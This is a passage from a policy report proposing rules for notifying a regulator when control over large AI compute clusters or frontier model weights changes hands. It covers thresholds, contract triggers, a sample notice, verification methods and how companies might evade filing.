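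The lower threshold would cover many more companies. At the prices Anthropic and Google agreed to pay SpaceX, the start-up Reflection AI's $150 million a month would rent between about 18,000 and 39,000 chips. Together, those chips could probably perform more than 10^19 but fewer than 10^20 16-bit operations per second. A regulator looking for possible new frontier developers would want to know about Reflection, but one interested only in who controls the largest clusters would not need to.

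10^20 seems a reasonable threshold for a first rule about control. It would cover Google's lease of about 110,000 SpaceX chips, if those chips are at least as fast as H100s, and would leave out most smaller customers. The threshold should probably rise as chips get faster, which is why the executive order told Commerce to update it regularly.

### MIRI's threshold of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposes a threshold about 6,000 times lower. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

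MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that figure and explains that the thresholds are meant to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size, sixteen H100s, could complete a small training run of 10^22 operations in about a week at full speed, but would need about two years to reach 10^24.

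The number makes sense for that purpose but would be far too low for a notice about ownership. Servers for AI chips often hold eight H100s, so a university department with three such servers would be over the threshold. It would have to report every time it replaced its cloud supplier or lent the servers to another department. *Article V* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes the aim as moving nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would then already know where the chips were and could add a change of tenant to their records.

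### Thresholds for models, and registries

A model needs a different threshold, because its importance doesn't depend on how many chips its holder has. The table compares the thresholds for clusters and models.

| Threshold | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 10^20 operations per second at one site | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked |
| Cluster above 10^20 across linked sites | BIS | Proposed, never final |
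| Cluster of 10^19 | Future of Life Institute | Suggested in a comment |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI | Proposed treaty |
| Model above 10^26 training operations, with a $500 million revenue test for the main duties | California and New York | California in force, New York from January 2027 |
| Model above 10^25 training operations | EU AI Act | In force |

The revenue test makes little sense for a notice about weights. A start-up with no sales could hold a copy of a frontier model, and the buyer of a model may matter more than the seller. The rule could instead cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whoever holds it. Coverage could end once someone lawfully publishes the weights, since there would then be no point in reporting each new holder.

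A registry would give the regulator a list of models to attach these notices to. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models with their national government before public release. Entries would include basic information about the developer, the compute used in training, the general type of hardware, security measures and test results. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year.

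The proposal is for a register of models and covers little about changes in control. If Birch updated its entry in January and sold the model in February, the government might not hear about the sale until July. A model that Birch kept for internal use wouldn't need an entry, even if someone else took control of it.

Its enforcement method is more promising. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of turnover, but would rely mainly on requiring other companies to check that a model is registered before they use it. A rule about control could similarly forbid cloud providers to load a newly acquired model until they had seen a receipt for the notice. That would give Fir, the buyer, a good reason to make sure the notice was filed.

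### How much control has to move

For shares, existing laws offer plenty of percentages. The harder job is to find an equivalent for contracts.

| Degree of control | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a private developer, or 50% of a public one | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| 25% of votes, or less with large business dealings | US banking rules | In force for banks |
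| Over 25%, over 50%, or 75% or more | UK National Security and Investment Act | In force for sensitive fields |
| 50% owned by blacklisted companies | US Affiliates Rule | Suspended |
| Power over important decisions, with no minimum stake | US foreign investment rules | In force for foreign investors |
| Power to start, stop or reassign work on 10^20 operations per second | None | Illustration |
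| Ability to run a frontier model without the developer's help | None | Illustration |

The rule could require notice when a party gains control of either 10^20 operations per second or more than half of any cluster above that size. Suppose Alder's data centre has 120,000 H100s and Birch lets Cedar, the investor, control four-fifths of them. Cedar's 96,000 chips perform just under 10^20 operations per second, so a rule with only the absolute threshold would miss a deal that gives Cedar most of a frontier cluster. A rule with only the percentage would cover that deal, but would also cover someone who rented four-fifths of a tiny cluster.

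Whether a change warrants notice also depends on which power changes hands. Nearly every cloud provider can suspend a customer, so reporting that power in each new contract would produce many identical forms. The rule could exempt an operator's ordinary power to suspend service but require notice when someone new gets that power or when an operator gains the right to use it on broader grounds.

Chips can be divided between organisations, but an organisation either has a complete working copy of a model's weights or doesn't. If it has one, it can run the whole model even if another organisation keeps every legal right to it. So the trigger for weights should be the first time a new organisation can run the model independently, with no minimum percentage.

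None of these thresholds covers a case where Birch's chief executive removes everyone else's access. A rule could set a minimum number of people who must be able to use each unreleased frontier model, and require notice if the number falls below it. Ten might be a reasonable starting point for discussion, but no law or proposal described here sets a minimum. The rule would also need to count people with the same permissions, because nine people who can only ask the model questions can't act as a check on one person who can retrain it.

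### Which contract events should count

The closest the US has come to a trigger for model weights is the abandoned export rule of January 2025, described in Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule would have required permission to export certain weights, but it would not have created a general notice requirement for transfers between American companies.

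The table sets out six contract events and possible deadlines. All of the deadlines are illustrations.

| Event | When control changes | Possible deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | When the chips or rights become available | Four business days after signing |
| Amendment | When the changed powers take effect | Four business days after signing |
| Termination notice | When the notice period ends | Two business days after giving notice |
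| Option exercise or lapse | When the resulting right begins or ends | Four business days after exercise or lapse |
| Lender foreclosure | When the lender can choose the operator or user | On default, and again within two days of taking over |
| Delivery of weights | When the recipient can run them | 30 days before delivery |

A contract may not give anyone new power until months after it is signed. If Birch signs in March for chips that Alder will install in December, a notice at signing gives the regulator nine months' warning. But data centres are often finished late, and the deal might collapse, so a short confirmation when Birch gets access would establish which company controls the chips.

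**Amendment.** The parties to a large lease may amend it dozens of times to correct addresses, adjust prices or replace a broken machine. The trigger should therefore cover only changes to the amount of computing, the permitted users, subletting, or the rights to suspend or end the service, including when those rights begin. The Colossus amendments would qualify because they added chips and moved the earliest termination dates.

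**A termination notice** is one of the more useful triggers because it comes before the lease ends. If SpaceX gave Anthropic 90 days' notice and told a regulator two business days later, the regulator would have nearly three months to find out what Anthropic would do without the chips. A regulator told only when the lease ended could do little more than record the change.

An option lets someone extend, enlarge or end an arrangement without negotiating a new contract. For example, Meta can extend its lease of the Hyperion campus after the first four years. If it did nothing, it would lose control of the campus when the lease expired, so the rule must cover options that lapse as well as those that are used. Options to buy shares need similar treatment. SpaceX agreed terms for a possible takeover of Cursor's maker in April, months before it completed the purchase.

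**Foreclosure.** Suppose Alder's subsidiary stops paying the lenders that financed its chips. The lenders may be able to seize and sell the chips, but Birch could keep running its jobs if the lenders had promised not to disturb a tenant that paid its rent. Control over future use would pass to the lenders first, and control over current jobs might pass later or not at all. The lenders should have the duty to report, because the subsidiary may no longer have any staff.

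American commercial law already requires lenders to warn a borrower before selling seized equipment, and ten days' notice is generally enough between businesses. Sending a copy of that warning to an AI regulator would cost almost nothing. If the borrower files for bankruptcy, that normally stops lenders from seizing anything for a while, which leaves more time.

**Delivery of weights.** The date when the recipient can first use the model matters more than the legal date of the licence. If Birch sends Dogwood an encrypted file in May and the key in June, Dogwood gains control of a working copy in June. The duty to give notice should arise once Dogwood has both the file and the key. Otherwise Birch could send the file months early, call it a backup and later release the key without telling anyone.

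The rule should ignore copies made within the same organisation. Developers copy weights constantly to spread work across servers, and a notice for each server would make the one about Dogwood hard to find. A copy on a cloud provider's machines should count only if the provider's staff could run or extract the model by themselves, or if the provider gained some right to decide who used it.

### Before or after the event

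Whether notice should come beforehand depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the event. Existing rules and proposals offer several models.

| Timing | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter, for plans up to six months ahead | BIS | Proposed, never final |
| Before closing, then usually a 30-day wait | US pre-merger law | In force |
| Before public release, then updates twice a year | McKernon and colleagues | Proposal |
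| Within four business days afterwards | SEC Form 8-K | In force for public companies |
| On transfer, with no stated number of days | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Advance notice is easiest to justify for model weights, because they are hard to get back once sent. A 30-day wait before sending a model to Dogwood would be a nuisance for Birch, but waits like this are normal for large mergers, and the two companies could use the time to negotiate. The wait would achieve little unless a regulator had the legal power to object.

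For a cluster lease, which is easier to reverse, notice a few days after signing will often be early enough. But if the new tenant can start a large training run on the day of signing, it can make a real start on that run within four business days. The rule could require advance notice when the chips are already running and a new user gets them immediately, but allow notice after signing when the chips won't arrive for months.

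Companies will object that advance notice of share sales could leak and move the market. The concern is fair, but they already give the merger agencies confidential notice of such sales. A quarterly list of plans would be less disruptive than a separate filing for each negotiation, but it would miss deals agreed and completed between reporting dates. Requiring event notices as well would catch those deals, though it would cause some duplicate reporting.

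Emergencies need a different approach. A supplier that has to cut off a customer using a model for an attack should act without waiting for permission, and could report within two business days. Lenders taking over a failing data centre may also need to act before they file a form, so that the cooling doesn't stop.

### Three rules and four events

Four events from 2026 give a rough test of how rules about shares and contracts would work. The three rules below are illustrations that no legislature has adopted. They would cover companies that train frontier models, control a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or resell frontier models on a large scale.

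- **Shares only:** the company reports when a new direct owner gets at least 25% of its votes in any general election of directors.
- **Contracts only:** the parties report when they sign, amend or end a contract that gives someone control over a covered cluster, a copy of frontier weights or large-scale resale of a frontier model.
- **Both:** a notice is due under either rule.

For the Colossus amendment, the contracts rule counts all the chips Anthropic can use afterwards. If it counted only the added chips, it would be unclear whether the amendment met the threshold. The new monthly fee could correspond to anywhere from 45,000 to 475,000 added chips, and 45,000 chips at H100 speeds would fall below the threshold.

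| Event in 2026 | Did control change? | Shares only | Contracts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX buys xAI | No, Musk kept control | Needless notice | No notice | Needless notice |
| SpaceX buys Cursor's maker | Yes, over the tool | Notice | Missed | Notice |
| SpaceX and Anthropic amend the Colossus lease | Yes, over the added chips | Missed | Notice | Notice |
| Anthropic lists its shares | Yes, if the listing includes the new founder share | Notice | Missed | Notice |
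| **Changes missed** | | **1** | **2** | **0** |
| **Needless notices** | | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Under the contracts rule, the notice about Cursor would have come two weeks late, when OpenAI said it would stop supplying the tool. The notice would have included the sale only because OpenAI had a change-of-control clause and chose to use it.

Anthropic's listing is the most debatable result. Any change in control came from the founders' special share, which decides only three of the seven board seats. If that falls short of a change in control, the notice was needless. The shares rule would then have one miss and two needless notices, the contracts rule one miss and no needless notices, and the combined rule no misses and two needless notices.

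The rule could avoid requiring a full notice for xAI by letting a company send a one-line update when its legal owner changes but the same person still controls it. With that exception, the combined rule would get all four events right on the first reading of Anthropic's listing. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the exception was written to fit these cases. The four events were also famous deals, and the test includes none of the routine contracts that would make up most filings under a real rule.

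The combined rule would create extra work. It would have required four or five filings in eight months about one coding tool, Cursor. A real rule would also need to define large-scale resale, or thousands of small apps built on frontier models might have to report every time they changed supplier.

The combined rule with the exception for a common controller still seems the best of these options, because a regulator can dismiss a needless notice in a few minutes but may take months to discover an unreported lease.

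None of the three rules would trigger a notice in January 2027, when SpaceX first regains the right to end part of the Colossus lease, so the notice of the amendment would have to include that date.

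## Writing, filing and checking a notice

The company that gives up control and the company that gains it should both file a notice, because the first knows what it has given away and the second knows what it can now do. If only one of them files, the regulator has nothing to compare the notice with. American merger law already requires the buyer and seller to file separately in most large deals. A joint form would be cheaper, but the two companies' accounts would then share any mistake or convenient omission.

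Sometimes the old and new controllers work for the same company. A chief executive who has removed everyone else's access to a model cannot be relied on to report it, so the duty to report could fall on the company's head of security.

A cluster's operator should also confirm the change, because its administrators create the new user's accounts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter arrangement for training runs, in which the developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model and the compute provider checks that notification before granting access. A rule on changes in control could similarly require the operator to keep the new accounts closed until it has seen a receipt for the notice.

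### A sample notice

In this invented example, Birch, an AI developer, leases 200,000 H100 chips from Alder, which owns and runs the data centre. Birch sublets 60% of them to Fir, another developer. No law requires this form, and its deadlines are only examples.

| Field | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Birch sublets 60% of cluster 0417 to Fir | Yes |
| Dates | Signed 1 March 2027, filed 5 March, access from 1 April | Yes |
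| Asset | 200,000 H100 chips at one site | Yes, except the address |
| Share that moves | 120,000 chips, or 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second | Yes |
| Share that stays | 80,000 chips, or 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second | Yes |
| Main owners | Birch: Ash (40% of votes) and Elm (22%). Fir: its founder (55%) | Yes |
| Who can start jobs | Before: Birch. After: Fir | Yes |
| Who can stop jobs | Before: Birch, or Alder if the rent is 30 days late. After: Fir, or Alder on the same terms | Yes |
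| Who can pass the chips on | Before: Birch, with Alder's consent. After: Fir, with consent from Birch and Alder | Yes |
| End of sublease | 31 March 2032, or 180 days after either side gives notice, which it may do from 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Options | Fir may take the other 80,000 chips from 1 October 2027 | Not until Fir uses it |
| Rent | $462 million a month | No |
| Safety commitments that continue | Alder tells both tenants about any break-in within 24 hours. Fir's published safety framework covers its own jobs | Yes |
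| Safety commitments that end | Birch's safety committee can no longer halt jobs on the 120,000 chips. It last tested that power on 12 February 2027 | Yes |
| Administrators | 14 people at Fir can start jobs, and 6 at Alder can shut machines down | Numbers only |
| Evidence | Contract and chip serial numbers | No |
| Next update | Confirmation of access by 5 April 2027 | Yes |

The combined speed of Fir's 120,000 chips is just over the illustrative threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days. Anyone who read the notice on 5 March would know Fir could complete a frontier-sized run before the end of April.

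Birch keeps fewer chips than the threshold, so it could stop filing about them unless the rule still covers a cluster after a split. This form is based on the assumption that the rule does.

For model weights, the asset section would instead list the model, its training compute, the number of copies outside the developer, and who holds the keys. The powers section would cover who may retrain the model, admit users and remove safeguards.

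Birch and Fir should update the notice when a power passes to another party, when a date in the notice changes, or when Fir uses its option or lets it lapse. They should also confirm once a year that nothing has changed. A permanent number for each cluster, such as 0417, would let an official find every notice about it. Without that number, the official could easily mistake the third amendment to a lease for a new lease.

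### Who reads it, and what is public

The office that receives the notice needs all of it. A merger authority mainly needs the sections on owners, vetoes and options, and an export-control authority needs those on owners and administrators. A party outside the executive branch, such as a legislative committee or an independent auditor, should at least see a log of which notices arrived and when. That would partly address Forethought's concern about a single recipient.

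| | Security argument for it | Trade-secret argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Outsiders can spot a hidden controller that officials missed | Rivals all give up the same facts, so none gains an edge | Thieves learn who holds weights |
| Confidential filing | Fewer people learn where to attack | Companies can answer frankly about prices and plans | Nobody outside can tell whether the regulator acted |
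| Split | Thieves don't get addresses or administrators' names | Prices and unused options stay private | Companies will try to move everything into the private half |

One reason to publish notices is that outsiders can find errors in them. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness went through Britain's public register of company owners and found about 4,000 listed as under two years old. Officials barely checked entries at the time, and nobody outside government could have found these mistakes if the register had been confidential.

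The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal other strategically sensitive information. Like the risk of theft, this risk matters more for a list of who holds a model's weights than for a large cluster that is already visible from outside.

The hardest item to classify as public or private is the date when either side may end the sublease. A competitor that knew the date could offer Birch a higher rent and leave Fir without chips. But Fir's customers would also want to know the date, and SpaceX and Anthropic both published such dates when they sold shares. The sample notice makes the date public and keeps the rent private.

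Companies may not trust the government with the private half of a notice. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that firms would need to trust that an aggressive regulator, or another agency that obtained the information, wouldn't use it against them. He thinks a demonstrably neutral private body could earn that trust more easily. Such a body could store contracts and serial numbers, but his scheme is voluntary, and a company trying to hide a change in control wouldn't join, so a government would still have to make filing compulsory.

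Splitting each notice into public and confidential fields seems best, provided the law lists the public ones. If companies could choose them case by case, most would probably publish little more than their names.

### Checking a notice

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declarations from finding what was left undeclared. The paper is about agreements between states, but an office that receives notices has to do both. The table applies the main checks to Fir's sublease. Most of the readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which grades 20 methods from currently deployable to speculative.

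| Check | What it can establish | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching filings | Whether Birch, Fir and Alder agree on chips, dates and powers | Anything they all leave out | Needs a legal duty but no new technology |
| Operator's customer records | Which account used which chips, and for how long | Chips that Fir owns or rents elsewhere | Companies already keep them for billing |
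| Customer ownership checks | Who owns Fir | Influence through side agreements | Required under some export rules since November |
| Chip registry | Who bought the chips | Who rents them | Near-term |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it | Near-term |
| Power and satellite data | Whether the site exists, and its rough size | Who the tenants are | Usable now for rough estimates |
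| Inspection | How many chips are present and who has accounts | Changes between visits | Usable now |
| Hardware attestation | Which chips work together as one cluster | Who may give the orders | Needs research at this scale |

None of the technical methods reveals who holds a contractual veto. Suppose Fir may not start a training run above 10^26 operations without Birch's permission. Fir's chips would draw the same power and report the same location with or without that restriction. Only the contract, or someone who knows about it, could reveal Birch's veto. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, though they can't say how well these would work against people determined to lie.

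**Matching** the companies' reports is the easiest check. If Birch and Alder report 120,000 chips and Fir reports 90,000, a clerk can spot the difference. The cause might be a late handover, or another company might be using the other 30,000 chips. Alder's billing records should show which.

Another advantage of billing records is that the provider wants them to be accurate. Ansari points out, however, that they cover only one provider at a time and omit chips on a developer's own premises. If Fir owned its cluster, there would be no independent provider to ask.

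#### Who owns the customer

Since 19 November 2026, American export rules have covered remote access to advanced chips as well as shipments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

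The BIS rule also applies to chips already installed. If an overseas data centre starts renting them to a restricted customer, the rental needs BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This requirement is unusually close to a duty triggered by a new tenant.

BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

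These records could help a notice office, but the companies keep them instead of filing them in a register. The records are also designed to identify customers from restricted countries, so a data centre operator could comply fully with the rule without asking whether one American customer can veto another's computing jobs.

#### Tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips will probably be more reliable than looking for data centres, because it may become possible to train one model across many small sites, and only a few companies make the chips. A registry would start with the manufacturer's serial numbers and record each sale.

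An inspector could then check a random sample of serial numbers. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, checking 300 would reveal at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, almost regardless of the site's size.

Location signals could replace some visits. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

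Industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chipmakers to track exported AI chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

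At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That makes it hard to argue that tracking can't work at all. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

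Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a committee version of the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspector arrived. Although Rehman disclaims legal expertise, the objection is sound. Nobody could quickly hide Fir's 120,000 chips, but an administrator could change the list of accounts within minutes, so an inspector checking control should collect that list unannounced.

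#### Power and satellites

An H100 uses about 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so Fir's chips need 84 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure for the first Colossus site, the whole of cluster 0417 would use about 280 megawatts. If Birch had reported only 50,000 chips there, someone checking the notice could tell from the electricity meter that the number was too low.

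The meter would probably not show the transfer. If Birch trains a model in March and Fir trains one in April, the site may draw 280 megawatts in both months. Satellite images would show the same roof and cooling towers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

Governments can learn more by combining sources. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. An official could then ask why a site with few declared chips uses so much electricity.

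#### Attesting a cluster

In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about itself that its owner can't easily forge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses using such methods to show which chips are connected for a training run. This could expose a sham transfer. If Fir's 120,000 chips kept exchanging large amounts of data with Birch's 80,000 after 1 April, a regulator would have good reason to ask whether Birch had really handed over the 120,000.

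A cooperative operator can already map its cluster with ordinary management software, but a dishonest one might alter the map. Network switches can't easily replace such a map, because each switch detects only the devices next to it. Operators also often replace broken chips, so even an accurate map soon goes out of date. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised machines could secretly link two clusters that appear separate.

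Ansari reports that the protected mode needed for secure attestation doesn't yet work across many chips at once. That finding rests on earlier papers about Nvidia's H100 generation, and Nvidia had planned to add such support, so newer chips may have it. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about whether hardware checks strong enough for rival states could be built. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

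*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would monitor a data centre's cables and calculate hashes of all the data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and require the developer to produce the matching data for a secure check. With 3,200 random checks, the auditor would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that had misreported 0.1% of its records. The device exists only as a design, and it wouldn't detect undeclared clusters.

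### Surveillance and new security holes

Ball's strongest objection is to monitoring inside the chip. He argues that it would be a government-mandated security vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a back door that would let officials watch all the computing on it. He notes that Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks at least partly through systems that the law requires for police wiretaps. He also expects such monitoring to push some AI work into an underground market.

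Supporters of verification accept much of this. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large amounts of computing, use methods that keep data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

Those safeguards would help, but under a rule about control, the regulator needs to know who can start and stop the jobs, not what the chips compute. The best evidence of who has that control is in contracts, account lists and bills. A notice rule should do without on-chip monitoring, which would add a security risk and still miss a contractual veto.

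Thieves could still target the regulator's own files. To reduce that risk, the regulator could borrow the idea of a hash from Cankaya and colleagues. Birch would file a hash of its contract and keep the text. If a dispute arose, the regulator could demand the contract and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it since the filing. Someone who copied the regulator's database would get only the public fields and a meaningless string of characters. But the regulator couldn't routinely read the contract, so it might miss a veto that the form had left out.

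### How filings fail

A company can easily avoid filing a notice by staying just below the threshold. If Fir rented 100,000 chips, it would be about 1,000 chips short of the threshold of 10^20 operations per second and wouldn't have to file. One such lease might be a coincidence, but several would suggest that lawyers were writing contracts to avoid the rule. A regulator that received only notices wouldn't see this pattern. Data-centre operators could therefore send it an annual list of every lease above half the threshold, with the chip count and the tenant's name.

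The same pattern can appear in shareholdings, for example when three friendly investors each hold 24.9% under a rule that applies from 25%. Shared lawyers, identical purchase dates or a habit of voting together would justify asking whether they act as a group.

Fir could instead set up three companies and have each rent 40,000 chips. BIS's new rule deals with splitting by adding up capacity across linked data centres and tracing through intermediaries to the company that ultimately benefits. A notice office could look for tenants that share directors, administrators or start dates. The form should also ask who guarantees the rent, which may be the best clue, because a landlord will rarely rent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to a new company unless a wealthier backer promises to pay.

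Options and similar contracts can postpone a filing, perhaps indefinitely. In 2008, a federal judge found that the hedge fund TCI had used swaps to avoid reporting its position in the railway company CSX. The swaps gave TCI the gains and losses on CSX shares that banks could hold. An appeals court later did not decide when such swaps count as ownership. An option that costs nearly as much as the asset is a warning sign, since few people pay that much for something they may never use.

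Fir also has an option on the other 80,000 chips. Together they perform fewer than 10^20 operations per second and make up only 40% of the cluster, so a rule that counted only the new chips might not require a notice if Fir exercised the option. As with the Colossus amendment, the rule should count all 200,000 chips that Fir would then control.

**Side letters** are harder to find. Birch and Fir could file an accurate sublease and sign a separate page that lets Birch veto large training runs. Matching their notices wouldn't reveal the veto, because both would omit it. One sign might be Fir repeatedly delaying runs until after meetings with Birch. The law could require a senior executive at each company to certify that the notice covers every related agreement. It could also prevent Birch from enforcing an undisclosed veto in court.

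Companies may also call an important contract "ordinary course", as SpaceX did with its Anthropic leases. A rule based on chip counts and named powers can avoid this by not exempting ordinary-course contracts. If the law does exempt them, a company that uses the exemption should have to report how many contracts it left out and their total capacity. A large total would show that the company had left out more than routine business.

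Penalties can be too small to matter. At the price per chip that Anthropic agreed with SpaceX in June 2026, Fir's rent is $462 million a month, or about $15 million a day. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day would equal roughly six seconds of rent. Even the record $5.6 million that three oil companies agreed to pay in January 2025, after a buyer took control of a rival before the merger waiting period ended, would cover only about nine hours. If large companies file late and pay the fine without complaint, they are probably treating it as a fee. Making Alder wait for a receipt before it opens Fir's accounts would cost Fir far more, because Fir would be paying for 120,000 chips it couldn't use.
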